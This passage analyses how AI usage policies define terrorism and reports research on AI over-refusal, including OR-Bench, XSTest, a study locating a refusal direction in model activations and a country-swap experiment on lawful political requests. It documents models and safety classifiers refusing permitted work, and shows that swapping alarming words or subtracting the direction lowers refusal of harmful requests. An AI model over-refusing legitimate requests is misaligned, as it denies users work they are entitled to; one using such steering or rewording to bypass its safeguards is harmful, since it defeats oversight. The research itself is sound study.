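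The missing definition of terrorism hardly matters when a user is planning an attack. The man in the first section who wants to drive out a neighboring community by force would break Anthropic's rule against facilitating any act of violence, whether or not anyone calls his group terrorist. He would also break OpenAI's rule, which covers "terrorism or violence".

The word "terrorism" matters more when a request contains no violence. Suppose someone asks for a fundraising page for an armed group's widows, or a recruitment poster only about dignity and homeland. Under Anthropic's policy, whether these requests are allowed depends almost entirely on whether the group is "associated with" terrorism or extremism. Governments also disagree most about these cases, because people who see the group as a liberation movement will regard the fundraising as charity.

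The companies also word their bans differently, so reviewers applying them could agree that someone was a terrorist and still reach different decisions about the same text. One example is an admiring obituary of a guerrilla commander who ordered attacks on civilians. DeepSeek forbids content that "glorifies" terrorism, which would cover the obituary. Anthropic forbids promoting terrorism, so a reviewer would have to decide whether praising the commander promotes what he did. Google forbids only what "facilitates" terrorism, and an obituary probably doesn't make another attack easier. At OpenAI, a reviewer would have to decide whether writing the obituary is a use "for" terrorism.

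In *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, Muir, Burnat and Joinson (2026) compared the full terms that Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI had in force in November 2025. They found large differences in how strict and specific the restrictions were, both for general users and for researchers. The terms raised particular difficulties for fields including security research and computational social science. A scholar who collects extremist pamphlets is in a similar position to the student in the first section, but may need the model to handle thousands of them. Google's policy at least allows exceptions on "educational, documentary, scientific, or artistic" grounds.

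The companies have also had to decide whose violence to exempt, the question that blocked the UN convention. Read literally, a ban on promoting "any act of violence" would cover a recruitment advertisement for a national army. Anthropic can adapt its restrictions by contract for certain government customers if it judges the contract's limits and safeguards adequate. OpenAI requires its own review and approval for national security uses, and its conditions for approved partners include human judgment over the use of force. A defense ministry can therefore ask for permission that a rebel army has no realistic way to get. There are good reasons for this, since a state is accountable under law in ways that most rebel groups are not. Still, this arrangement is closer to the coordinator's text in the UN talks than to the OIC's, and neither company presents it as a position on what terrorism is.

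### From depicting support to giving it

Anthropic has changed the wording of its rule more than once. Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), in force from September of that year, did not allow users to "threaten, incite, promote, or actively encourage violence or terrorism". It did not mention extremism and had no clause about support for organizations. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), effective 6 June, added violent extremism and a ban on content that would "depict support for organizations or individuals associated with" extremism, terrorism or hateful behavior.

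The current policy instead forbids users to "provide material support". ConductAtlas recorded that wording in the version in force in spring 2026, which it dates to 15 September 2025. The change came after June 2024 and most likely took effect on that September date. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) summarizes some of the September changes but doesn't mention the new verb, so readers can only guess why Anthropic chose it.

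The two clauses cover different requests. The 2024 clause forbids depictions of support for groups that count as extremist, so it would forbid a novelist's scene in which villagers cheer such a militia, or a museum's mock-up of such a group's 1970s propaganda poster. The current clause does not forbid either, because neither gives the group anything, although someone could still argue that the poster promotes the cause.

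However, the current clause could cover services that don't involve depicting anything. "Material support" comes from American criminal law, where it includes money, training, lodging and many kinds of service. The clause would cover a bookkeeper who wants help with the accounts of an extremist group's front company. It might also cover a lawyer's assistant translating a lease for someone "associated with" hateful behavior, unless a reviewer reads that phrase narrowly. The revision is a clear improvement for fiction and history, but it makes the definition of the group more important, since it forbids harmless services solely because of who receives them.

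The same update loosened Anthropic's rules on lobbying and campaign content. Anthropic had banned all such content, and users told it that the ban got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing. It replaced the blanket ban with narrower bans on deceptive or disruptive uses and on voter and campaign targeting, but it hasn't similarly narrowed its rules on terrorism.

Google also changed the verb in its rule. An earlier version of its *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* forbade "promoting or generating violent extremism or terrorist content", while the current one forbids content that facilitates violent extremism or terrorism. The new wording is narrower, since people can promote a cause without making an attack any easier. But Google's *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* presents the update as a simplification, with no new policies and no change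 in enforcement. If enforcement didn't change, Google's reviewers were applying a standard that didn't depend on either verb, and a reader comparing the two versions would wrongly conclude that Google had started allowing more content.

OpenAI uses the same wording on terrorism today as in its *Usage policies* (2025), and its *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) lists no change on the subject.

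### Leaving the word undefined

A company that keeps terrorism as a category can leave the word undefined, adopt an official list of groups, or write its own definition. Most developers leave it undefined, and there is a reasonable case for doing so. New groups appear, old ones split or change their names, and attackers often belong to no group. A reviewer who knows the circumstances can respond to such cases without waiting for a rule change. Courts work with undefined words such as "reasonable" for the same reason. A propagandist could also use a precise definition to write material that falls just outside it.

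According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), classifiers and other automated tools flag conversations, and trained staff then assess them in context, including the surrounding conversation and the user's behavior over time. OpenAI uses human reviewers because automated systems may miss intent or nuance. Users can appeal. Google's page on enforcing its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* also describes a combination of automated systems and human review.

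This kind of judgment is probably better than any definition for detecting a planned shooting. It works less well for a contested term, because reviewers have to rely on their own politics or their employer's, and the Israeli survey showed how far politics can broaden the word's meaning. Training can make reviewers consistent with each other, but only if the trainer has a definition in mind, which means the company is using a definition it hasn't published.

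Mistakes are harder to correct when companies don't explain their decisions. Canada's Supreme Court published its reading of "terrorism" in *Suresh*, but AI companies normally give no such explanation when they refuse a user's request. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) reports that in a 2023 survey of ten leading developers, all ten disclosed which uses they prohibited, but only three disclosed how they enforced the rules and only two gave users any justification when they did so. Some companies have published more since then, but a user who appeals against a finding of "promoting terrorism" still has to guess what the reviewer thought the words meant.

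If a company's rules don't define "terrorism", what the model treats as terrorism also depends on its training. A longer paper with the same title, *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), shows how closely public rules and training can correspond. Meta's technical report on Llama 2 named "terrorism" among the illicit activities that its training on human preferences was meant to reduce, in a list that matched the model's license. If neither the rules nor the training defines the word, the next generation of models may apply it differently because they learned from different text and different raters, and users will then get different answers under the same policy.

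### Adopting an official list

In 2016, Microsoft instead used the UN Security Council's consolidated sanctions list to identify terrorist organizations when deciding what to remove from consumer services such as its note-taking program OneNote. Windows Central's *Microsoft pledges to remove terrorist content from its online services* quotes the company's reason: "There is no universally accepted definition of terrorist content".

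Microsoft's rule covered material that came from or supported a listed organization and that also depicted graphic violence, encouraged violent action, endorsed the organization or its acts, or encouraged people to join. CNNMoney (2016) shortened this to anything that supports a listed organization, which is considerably broader. A rater using the short version might remove an appeal for medical supplies that the full rule would allow.

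The strongest argument for using a list is that people can check it. Raters who look up a name should nearly always agree, as the annotators in *Same Operation, Different Permission* did when they had records to check. An AI company also has no intelligence service or court, so it is badly placed to investigate who ordered a bombing in a country where it has no staff, and it can reasonably prefer the findings of bodies that do this work. The Security Council committee that maintains the UN list's entries on al-Qaeda and the Islamic State works by consensus among all fifteen members, so those entries usually have the agreement of governments that often disagree on other issues.

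The same consensus keeps the list short. Its terrorism entries mostly concern al-Qaeda, the Islamic State, the Taliban and people connected with them. Hamas, Hezbollah and most far-right groups are not on it, though the United States and others list the first two as terrorist. The consolidated list also includes people whom the Council sanctioned for other reasons, such as work on North Korea's weapons programs, so a company can't treat everyone on it as a terrorist.

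Microsoft still uses the UN list to identify terrorists, but it has its own description of "violent extremists", which includes people who "embrace an ideology of violence or violent hatred towards another group". This description can cover a man who plans a massacre alone and belongs to no group, whom a list of organizations would not include. But it also requires someone to decide whether a revolutionary who has never hurt anyone embraces "an ideology of violence", which is the kind of judgment the list was supposed to avoid.

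National lists cover more groups but depend more on one government's foreign policy and criminal law. The choice of list can matter a great deal.

### Three groups, three lists

Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham grew out of the Nusra Front, al-Qaeda's branch in Syria. In 2018 the United Nations and the United States added the new name to their listings of the Nusra Front. In December 2024 the group led the offensive that overthrew Bashar al-Assad, and its leader, Ahmed al-Sharaa, became Syria's president. The group announced in January 2025 that it was dissolving. The United States revoked its designation as a foreign terrorist organization that July, and Britain lifted its ban in October. In November the Security Council removed al-Sharaa and his interior minister from its sanctions list but kept the group on it.

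Palestine Action is a British protest group that damages the property of companies it accuses of arming Israel. Britain banned the group under its terrorism law in July 2025, after activists broke into an air base and sprayed paint on two military aircraft. The law covers serious damage to property for a political cause. Police then arrested more than 2,000 people, most of them for holding signs supporting the group. In February 2026 the High Court found the ban unlawful but left it in force while the government appealed.

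The United States listed eight criminal groups as foreign terrorist organizations in February 2025, including the Sinaloa and Jalisco New Generation cartels and the Venezuelan gang Tren de Aragua. Canada listed seven groups on the same day, despite the motive requirement in its criminal law. Mexican president Claudia Sheinbaum warned that Mexico would not accept the American decision as a pretext for violating its sovereignty.

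At the end of 2025, the three lists gave completely different answers.

| Group | UN sanctions list | US foreign terrorist organizations | British banned groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham | Listed | Removed in July 2025 | Removed in October 2025 |
| Palestine Action | Not listed | Not listed | Added in July 2025 |
| Jalisco New Generation Cartel | Not listed | Added in February 2025 | Not listed |

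Each list contained only one of the three groups, and it was a different one each time. Courts and governments can change these entries at short notice, and may have done so since, so a company that relies on a list has to keep checking it. Keeping up with changes is harder for a company that makes models than for one that removes posts.

A model learns about a group from text written before its training ended. Suppose a company follows the American list and its model learned from text up to the end of 2024, which describes Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham as a designated terrorist organization with roots in al-Qaeda. A year later, a Syrian civil servant asks for a speech honoring the group's fighters who now serve in the new army. The group is no longer on the list, so the rule, properly read, no longer forbids the speech on that ground, but the model may well refuse. This over-refusal would affect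 the people who have most reason to write about the group.

With Palestine Action, the error is the opposite one. A model trained before July 2025 has training data that describes a protest group that occupies factories and throws red paint. Britain banned the group as a terrorist organisation that month. If the developer follows the British list, the model should now refuse to write a leaflet urging people to join, but it would probably still write one. The developer would also have to decide where the rule applies. Using the British list everywhere would deny a student in Chicago help with an opinion piece that is legal there, but using it only in Britain would mean answering the same request differently in London and Dublin.

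In February 2026 the High Court found the ban on Palestine Action unlawful, but the group was still on the list. A company whose policy refers to the list would go on refusing support for the group, while one whose policy refers to groups "lawfully designated" as terrorist would then need legal advice on what its model should do.

Listing the cartels as terrorist organizations matters least for the most harmful requests. A model should refuse to help a cartel smuggle fentanyl or kill a witness however the cartel is classified, and the policies already forbid both. The label matters more for requests that are less clearly harmful. Mexican musicians have written ballads in praise of traffickers for decades, and under the American list such a song praises a terrorist organization. A shopkeeper in Michoacán who asks how to budget for the protection money that a cartel demands is the victim of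 a crime, but under a rule against material support that relies on the American list, the shopkeeper is also planning to fund terrorists. A model trained before the February 2025 listing would probably help with both the song and the budget, and for the shopkeeper at least, that seems better than refusing.

Developers can reduce the delay by keeping the list outside the model. A safety classifier that reads the policy at the moment of use could use an updated list the same day. But this works better for adding names than for removing them. If either the classifier or the model can refuse, a new name takes effect as soon as the classifier has it, but deleting a name from the classifier's list doesn't undo refusals that the model learned in training. Over-refusal is therefore likely to last longer for groups that governments have removed from a list, unless the company retrains the model or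 gives it explicit instructions. Those instructions may not work perfectly, for reasons that a later section covers.

A deeper problem with using designations as a definition is that they reflect what a government wants to do about a group now rather than what the group did. The Nusra Front's bombings of civilians were terrorism under the 1999 financing convention when they happened, and Washington's decision to delist the group in July 2025 didn't change that. A policy that depends entirely on the American list would lose its basis for treating praise of those bombings as praise of terrorism once the group was removed, unless it had a separate rule about praising the killing of civilians.

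### Writing a definition and answering for it

A company can avoid these changes by writing its own definition. It could start from Article 2(1)(b) of the financing convention, which nearly every government has accepted. Raters could apply the definition to a lone attacker, a dissolved movement or a group that no government has noticed. Critics could also object to specific wording, and the company could correct it in public.

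In 2018 Facebook defined a terrorist organization as a nongovernmental group that commits premeditated violence against people or property to intimidate a population, government or international organization for a political, religious or ideological aim. Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, then the UN's special rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, objected that this was far too broad. She argued that it could classify every rebel army as a terrorist organization, including those that attacked only soldiers and obeyed the laws of war. In 2019 Facebook published a revised definition that put more weight on violence against civilians.

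Facebook had taken a side on several of the questions that divide states. Its definition exempted governments, counted damage to property and required a political or similar motive. The Medellín cartel might therefore have fallen outside it, while a sabotage campaign that hurt nobody could have met it. Many people would reject both results, but they could see which parts of the definition produced them, and Ní Aoláin could name the words she wanted Facebook to change. Critics can't do this when a rule uses the word "terrorism" without defining it.

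A definition based on Article 2(1)(b) would treat the three groups differently from any of the lists. It would not cover Palestine Action's damage to aircraft unless activists also meant to kill or seriously injure someone. It would cover some of the cartels' acts but not others. In October 2019, Sinaloa cartel gunmen fought soldiers and spread terror through Culiacán until the government released a captured son of the cartel's former leader, which clearly meets the requirement of compelling a government. A killing over a smuggling route usually does not. Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham's history includes attacks that would meet the definition, but the definition doesn't specify how long a group remains terrorist after it stops, so the company would have to decide. Governments settle this by removing a group from their lists on a particular date.

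Applying a definition also requires facts. To decide whether a bombing was meant to kill civilians, someone must know what the target was and what the bombers believed about it, and the parties usually give conflicting accounts. A model asked about an obscure group may have learned only one side's version. Official lists are useful again here, as evidence about a group's conduct that a rater can weigh against other evidence, although a busy rater may let the list settle the question.

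Companies also have commercial reasons to prefer one definition to another. A developer that sells to a defense ministry will find it easier to exempt governments from its definition of terrorism, and one that wants a license to operate in a country may find it hard to avoid calling that country's opponents terrorists. This pressure remains when a company publishes its definition, but outsiders can then see when the company has given in to it, which is harder if the word is left undefined. If the company relies on a government list instead, governments make the decision, and they have interests of their own.

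If a company keeps the category, writing a definition therefore seems the best of the three choices. The company would treat official lists as evidence and state any legal duties tied to those lists separately. Defining the term takes more work than using a single word, because the company needs people who can defend the definition and will still lose some arguments about it.

The rule would also have to define "promote". The student in the first section wanted a summary of an armed movement's reasons for its bombing campaign. Even if the movement clearly fits the company's definition of terrorism, the student should still get the summary when "promote" means urging others to support or repeat the bombings, but may not get it when "promote" means presenting the bombers' reasons without condemning them.

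## How much does a single word change whether a model refuses?

If the word "bombing" is enough to make the model refuse, even a careful definition of "promote" won't help the student in the first section, who would find it hard to ask about a bombing campaign without using that word. Tests such as XSTest count refusals of safe requests that contain alarming words. A study from November 2026 comes closer to measuring the effect of a label because it changed one word at a time.

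### Safe requests that look dangerous

Röttger and colleagues wrote XSTest's safe prompts by hand, 25 for each of ten types. One type uses words that also have a dangerous meaning, another describes violence in a game or sport, and another asks for the definition of something alarming. The type closest to the student's question concerns historical events, such as Saddam Hussein's invasion of Kuwait. Llama 2 fully refused 8 of these 25 questions with its original system prompt and 1 without it.

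Röttger and colleagues attributed such refusals to "lexical overfitting", or oversensitivity to particular words or phrases. With its standing instructions, Llama 2 fully refused 24 of the 25 prompts set in games, sports and similar contexts, though most of these refusals acknowledged that the context was safe. But the words can't be the whole explanation, because full refusals across all 250 prompts fell from 38% to 14% when the instructions were removed and the prompts stayed the same. Full refusals by a small model from the French company Mistral rose from 0.8% to 9.6% when it was instructed to be careful. An alarming word seems to matter more when something else has already made the model cautious.

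In *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) automated the writing of such prompts. They had a model with few restrictions write harmful requests and then turn each one into several harmless requests that might still draw a refusal. Three other models voted on whether each result was safe. This produced 80,000 prompts in ten categories, including violence and hate but not terrorism. They also selected about 1,000 hard prompts that several leading models had refused, and added some 600 harmful ones for contrast.

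Claude 3 Opus refused 91.0% of the hard prompts, and its successor Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 43.8%. An early version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 57.4% and a later one 12.7%, though the later version also refused only 62% of the harmful requests. Across 32 models, those that refused more harmful requests usually refused more safe ones too (the rank correlation was 0.89, where 1 means identical rankings). Ordinary users would see lower refusal rates, because the set consists of prompts that models had already refused. The rates also depend on the panel that judged the prompts safe. Cui and colleagues left Claude 3 Opus off that panel because it was overly conservative, then counted its refusals of prompts the panel had approved as errors.

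Newer models rarely refuse the safe prompts in XSTest, the older of the two tests. In August 2026, Jordan ran both tests on six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google (*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, 2026). The models refused 0.4% to 2.8% of XSTest's safe prompts, but 6.2% to 32.8% of OR-Bench's hard ones.

Claude Opus 5 had the lowest of those rates on the hard prompts, 6.2%, but that figure counts only the model's own refusals. A separate safety classifier blocked another 17.4%, nearly three quarters of the refusals a user would have seen. Anthropic says Opus 5 has among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model, which may well be true without the classifier. Anthropic also says the classifiers for Fable 5.1, a later and more capable model, will keep blocking some harmless uses because the model is skilled at cyberattacks.

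A good score on XSTest may also be a poor guide to how a model handles political requests. *SSP-Bench*, a 2026 benchmark that generates new prompts, found no clear relation between models' XSTest scores and their over-refusal on its own prompts. Models wrongly refused an average of 13.3% of its harmless requests about sensitive historical and political topics, compared with 3.3% of those that touched on illegal activities. Developers may have reduced wrongful refusals of prompts like XSTest's without doing the same for political questions.

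None of these tests can show how much a particular word contributes to a refusal. The safe prompts in OR-Bench differ in many ways from the harmful ones they came from, and a model could be reacting to any of those differences.

### Changing one word at a time

*Which Words a Model Fears* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026) tested eight open models, which anyone can download and inspect. Five belong to Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family and range from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The others are Meta's Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, Google's Gemma 4 E2B and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini. In most experiments each model answered every prompt ten times, which reduces the effect of chance. A separate model counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a sentence saying the assistant could not, would not or was not allowed to do what the user asked.

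In the first experiment, the researchers added an unrelated word, one of 99 words for harmful things, to requests from a dataset of harmful requests. They used 130 requests that every model had answered at least some of the time. Adding the word at the end of the request raised refusal rates by 10 percentage points in the smallest Qwen model and by 49 in the largest, with the other six models in between. Adding it at the beginning or in the middle mostly had smaller effects.

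Because the requests were harmful, many of these extra refusals were the result a usage policy is meant to produce, although the models refused for a poor reason. It's also debatable whether the request stayed the same once the word was added. In a separate chat, one of the Qwen models could often name the word that didn't belong, and it refused more often even on requests where it identified the word almost every time. But when it refused a harmless request with an alarming word added, it nearly always treated the word as part of what the user wanted. A person might also wonder about a request for a dinner menu that ended with the name of a weapon.

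The second experiment is closer to relabeling. The researchers took harmless requests from OR-Bench's hard set that a model had refused, and replaced one word with a synonym not associated with harm. The refusal rate fell by 3 to 28 points, depending on the model. When they instead replaced a word with little influence on refusal, the rate changed by at most 2 points, which could easily be chance. The drop therefore didn't come from rewording alone or from asking again.

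The synonyms may have changed the meaning of some requests. A model proposed them, and two other models later checked whether each edited request still asked for the same thing. The stricter judge, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, accepted 61% of the replacements, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 accepted 79%. GPT-6 Luna also rejected 14% of the inert-word replacements, so some of its rejections may reflect strictness more than a change in meaning. Among the requests that both judges accepted, replacing the word lowered refusal by 2 to 16 points.

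That range is the better estimate of the label effect in these models. A milder word often makes the request itself milder. Replacing "massacre" with "attack" leaves out that many people died, so a model that responds differently may be reacting to the missing fact. By the reasoning in the first section, replacing "terrorist" with "militant" leaves the request the same if both words name the same people, but a judge that takes "terrorist" to state a fact about those people might reject the pair.

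### How the researchers found a direction that affects refusal

Zhang and colleagues also studied what the added words change inside the models. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. The researchers recorded one of these lists from a late layer, just before the model began its answer. They looked for a direction, a particular pattern of increases and decreases across the whole list.

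They paired 24 harm words with neutral words of similar length, such as "bomb" with "garden", and added each word to the end of 96 prompts. For every prompt and pair, they subtracted the list for the neutral version from the list for the harmful version. Subtraction removes whatever the two versions share, including the prompt itself and the oddity of having an extra word at the end. This gave 2,304 differences, each of which they split into four parts:

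D(p, w) = μ + A(p) + B(w) + I(p, w)

D(p, w) is the difference for prompt p and word pair w, and μ is the average of all the differences. A(p) is the part specific to the prompt, B(w) is the part specific to the word pair, and I(p, w) is the part that only their combination produces. In the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, on which the researchers developed the method, μ accounted for 30% of the total (measured by squared size) and B(w) for 15%. Different harm words therefore moved the model's state in much the same direction, μ. If each word had changed the state in its own way, μ would have been small and B(w) large. "Rifle", "bomb" and "grenade" matched the shared direction least well and also had the weakest effect on refusal.

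To check whether the average, μ, held for new examples, the researchers computed it from some of the prompts and words and tested it on others. In that test, 95% of the differences still pointed the same way, and larger shifts along μ went with larger increases in refusal (a rank correlation of 0.65). They repeated the analysis in all eight models, using a separate direction for each, and the correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.77.

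To test whether the shift causes refusal or only correlates with it, the researchers changed the models' internal state directly. Adding 1.5μ while a model processed an unaltered request raised refusal by 4 to 39 points. Subtracting the same amount after a harm word had been added lowered refusal by 9 to 28 points, which undid 41% to 92% of the word's effect. Half the amount changed refusal the same way but by less, while random vectors of the same size changed it by at most 2 points. This is strong evidence that, in these models, the words raise refusal largely by moving the internal state along the direction of μ.

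The idea of a refusal direction is older than Zhang and colleagues' work. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a direction in each of 13 open models that they could use to switch refusal on or off. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) showed in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* that this account was incomplete because different kinds of refusal correspond to different directions, although moving a model's state along any of them had almost the same effect on how much it refused. So μ is probably one of several directions that influence refusal. Zhang and colleagues derived it from words, whereas earlier researchers compared harmful requests with harmless ones.

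### A score for 71,583 words

The researchers used this direction to score 71,583 English words. They added the words, one at a time, to the end of 48 harmless requests that the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model tended to refuse, and measured how far each word moved the model's state along μ. A word's score is its average shift. They call high-scoring words "feared" and low-scoring words "courage" words, though the scores only measure shifts in the state, which is a list of numbers.

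Sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crimes have the highest scores. Weapon words score lower, but still higher than most of the vocabulary. "Gun" scores higher than about 98% of the words, "bomb" higher than about 97% and "shoot" higher than about 91%.

These ranks depend heavily on the requests used to measure them. The researchers made a second table using 40 plainly harmless requests that the model almost never refused. In it, "bomb" fell to the 70th percentile, "gun" to the 65th and "shoot" to the 25th, and the order of all the words agreed only weakly with the first table (a rank correlation of 0.32). The researchers then tested new prompts, half of them harmful, which the model refused about half the time. The first table was much better at predicting which words would raise refusal on these prompts. Weapon words thus seem to have the most effect on requests that already look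 doubtful, much as the words in XSTest had more effect on Llama 2 when it had cautious instructions.

The paper gives no rank for "terrorist", "extremist", "militant" or "insurgent", but the researchers released the full tables, where readers can look them up. The published results do include one political word, "antisemitic", which is among the ten highest-scoring words in the second table and ranks above 99.8% of the vocabulary in the first. People use the word mainly to condemn hatred of Jews, so someone who wants help reporting abuse at a school is likely to use it. When the researchers added the ten words to 20 harmless requests, the refusal rate was at least 25% for every word, compared with 2% or less for nearly all the neutral comparison words. A word that names a wrong can evidently raise refusal as much as an obscene one, which is a reason to test "terrorist" and "extremist" too.

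The ranks alone would not show the label effect of writing "terrorist" instead of "militant". Zhang and colleagues found that the gap between two words' scores barely predicted how much refusal fell when one replaced the other (correlations of −0.05 to 0.16). The shift that the replacement caused in the particular request predicted the drop much better (0.31 to 0.80). A developer who wants to know the label effect therefore has to run matched requests.

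The tables do predict broader differences. For each model, the researchers added 40 words from across the vocabulary to new requests. Words from the top of the model's own table raised refusal by 32 to 71 points compared with words from the bottom. But the models' tables agree only moderately, and just 60 words are in the top 1% for all eight. A company therefore can't rely on another company's list of trigger words, and avoiding a word that one model tends to refuse may not help a user with another model.

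None of the six kinds of words that the researchers had guessed would lower refusal did so. These 24 words suggested an educational, professional, fictional or similarly innocent purpose, and the ones that suggested containment raised refusal slightly. The words that did lower refusal of harmless requests mostly describe a tone or style of writing, which has no bearing on whether a request is safe.

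### Harmful requests with a milder word

Models are also less likely to refuse some harmful requests when the most alarming word is replaced with a harmless one. The researchers tried this on harmful requests that the models had refused. For about a quarter of the requests, no harmless word would have kept the meaning, and another 11% of the attempts failed other checks. In the remaining 64%, refusal fell by 8 to 23 percentage points. This matters because a developer could reduce sensitivity to words without any loss of safety if it caused only over-refusal.

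The table shows these results alongside those from a further run on harmless requests, in which each model's own scores determined which word to replace and with which synonym. All changes are in percentage points.

| Model | Harmless requests: refused at first | Change after replacing the highest-scoring word | Change after replacing an inert word | Harmful requests: change in refusal | Change in share of answers rated harmful |
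|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 33.1% | −14.5 | −3.6 | −15.7 | −1.4 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 62.9% | −24.6 | −1.8 | −19.5 | +2.6 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 92.9% | −27.8 | −3.7 | −11.4 | +1.0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 93.7% | −23.2 | −2.3 | −9.1 | +0.2 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 89.7% | −28.7 | −5.0 | −7.6 | +0.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12.7% | −5.2 | −1.1 | −22.6 | +4.1 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 87.9% | −26.1 | −2.3 | −12.4 | +2.1 |
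| Phi-4-mini | 48.1% | −20.4 | −3.3 | −17.4 | +1.2 |

The refusal rate for harmful requests fell much more than the rate of harmful answers rose. In the worst case, Llama 3.2, the share of answers that a safety classifier rated harmful rose from about 10% to 14%, while refusal fell by almost 23 points. The definition of refusal probably explains part of this gap, because it excludes responses that quietly change the subject or give only a warning, and these don't help with anything harmful. The classifier may also have missed some harmful answers.

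Here too, some replacements may have changed the meaning of the request. GPT-6 Luna judged that only 58% of the replacements in harmful requests left the request the same, and refusal fell by 1 to 11 points among those. In the run on harmless requests, it accepted a third of the replacements, and refusal fell by 5 to 19 points among those. An effect remains in both runs without the doubtful pairs, but it is smaller than the table suggests.

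Most of the effect came from removing the alarming word, regardless of which synonym replaced it. On the harmless requests, a randomly chosen acceptable synonym lowered refusal by 4 to 24 points, and choosing the lowest-scoring one lowered it by only 2 to 8 points more. If contested terms behave the same way, avoiding "terrorist" may affect refusal much more than the choice between "militant", "fighter" and "member". Nobody has tested this with the scores, and "militant" may itself score high.

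### Would larger models behave the same way?

All eight models have at most 27 billion parameters, and companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google offer far more capable ones. The five Qwen models give some idea of the effect of size. From 2 billion parameters upward, removing the most alarming word from a harmful request reduced refusals less in larger models, by 19.5 points in the 2-billion model and 7.6 in the largest. On harmless requests there was no such improvement, and the largest model had the largest drop. Five models from one developer are weak evidence, but if the pattern holds in other families, larger models get better at recognizing harmful requests whatever the wording, but still over-refuse because of single words.

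The leading closed models also refuse far fewer of these requests. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen model refused 88.6% of OR-Bench's hard prompts, compared with the 6.2% to 32.8% that Jordan measured for the closed models. Better wording can lower a 6% refusal rate by at most 6 points, although a single word may still cause those few refusals.

There is little direct evidence on closed models. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) had models choose between a sure option and a gamble. Claude Opus 5.5 refused one task on 89% of calls when the gamble came first and on 1% when the sure option came first, although the choice was the same. The older Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 never refused. The refusals appear to have come from a safety filter that returns no explanation, so the experimenters couldn't find the cause. This example involves the order of the options rather than a contested term, but it shows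 that wording can still determine whether a recent commercial system refuses.

The word study also covers only English. People often write about an armed movement in the language of the country where it fights, and that language's usual words for the movement's members may have quite different connotations. Zhang and colleagues expect their method could produce a table for each language, which would show whether a word and its translation affect a model equally.

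The study doesn't establish what causes the sensitivity, though *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) links part of it to stock refusal sentences in training data. The study also didn't test requests that name another country or group.

Their main recommendation is that people who design safety tests make the same requests with and without a contested word, and include harmless requests that contain it. A refusal rate depends partly on the words in the test requests, so two companies could test equally cautious models and publish different rates. Suppose a company checks its rule on terrorism with 300 requests that all include the word "terrorist". A high refusal rate could mean that the model recognizes support for attacks on civilians, or that it refuses any request containing the word. The company couldn't tell which from those 300 requests alone.

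## How much does the answer change with the country or group named?

A referent swap changes the country or group named in a request and keeps the other words the same, the reverse of what the word study did. If a model helps with a petition in Canada and refuses the same petition in China, the word "petition" can't be the reason for the difference.

Most experiments that swap the country or group named in a request use governments, nationalities and religions, not armed groups. They are still useful to someone drafting a rule on terrorism. Such a rule requires a model to treat requests differently depending on the group named, and these experiments measure how much models already do that when the policy gives them no clear reason to.

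### The same petition in Canada and in China

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote 216 requests from an "ordinary citizen" who wants help with lawful, nonviolent political activity. The requests cover 18 policy topics, such as pension reform and rules on online speech. For each topic, half the requests ask for help organizing other people, such as in a protest, petition, boycott or strike. The other half ask for help with something the citizen writes alone, such as an opinion piece. Half the requests support the government's policy and half oppose it. Every request comes in three versions, set in two Chinese cities, two cities in a foreign democracy or two invented towns. Only the place names and the word for the government differ.

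The researchers gave the requests in English to four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6), four American ones (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) and two small open models.

| Models | Refusals, China | Refusals, foreign democracy | Refusals, invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
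| Two small open models | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

The Chinese models' refusal rate was 62 percentage points higher for China than for a foreign democracy. Kimi, for instance, gave a detailed plan for organizing a petition in a Canadian city, but when the cities were Chinese, it refused and pointed the user to official channels. Refusal rates for invented towns were close to those for real foreign cities, which shows that the models weren't reacting simply to a place being named. Two AI reviewers coded the replies, and human coders who checked a sample of 480 found a similar gap.

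The gap varied a lot between models. It was 79 percentage points for DeepSeek and 38 for Doubao, which also refused 61% of the requests about foreign democracies.

The American models also had a gap, of 23 points, so Chinese developers' models aren't the only ones sensitive to China. But every foreign country in the experiment was a democracy, so the results don't show whether a model reacts to China in particular or to any state that punishes dissent.

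On average, organizing other people affected refusals more than opposing the government did. The next table shows the Chinese models' refusal rates, averaged over the three kinds of place.

| Request | Supports the government's policy | Opposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Writing alone | 23.6% | 41.7% |
| Organizing others | 53.7% | 65.7% |

Refusal rose by 27 points when a request involved organizing and by 15 when it opposed the government. These models refused to help with a pro-government rally more often than with an anti-government essay. Liu and colleagues compare this with earlier research on Chinese social media, which found that censors tolerate much criticism but suppress posts that could bring people onto the streets.

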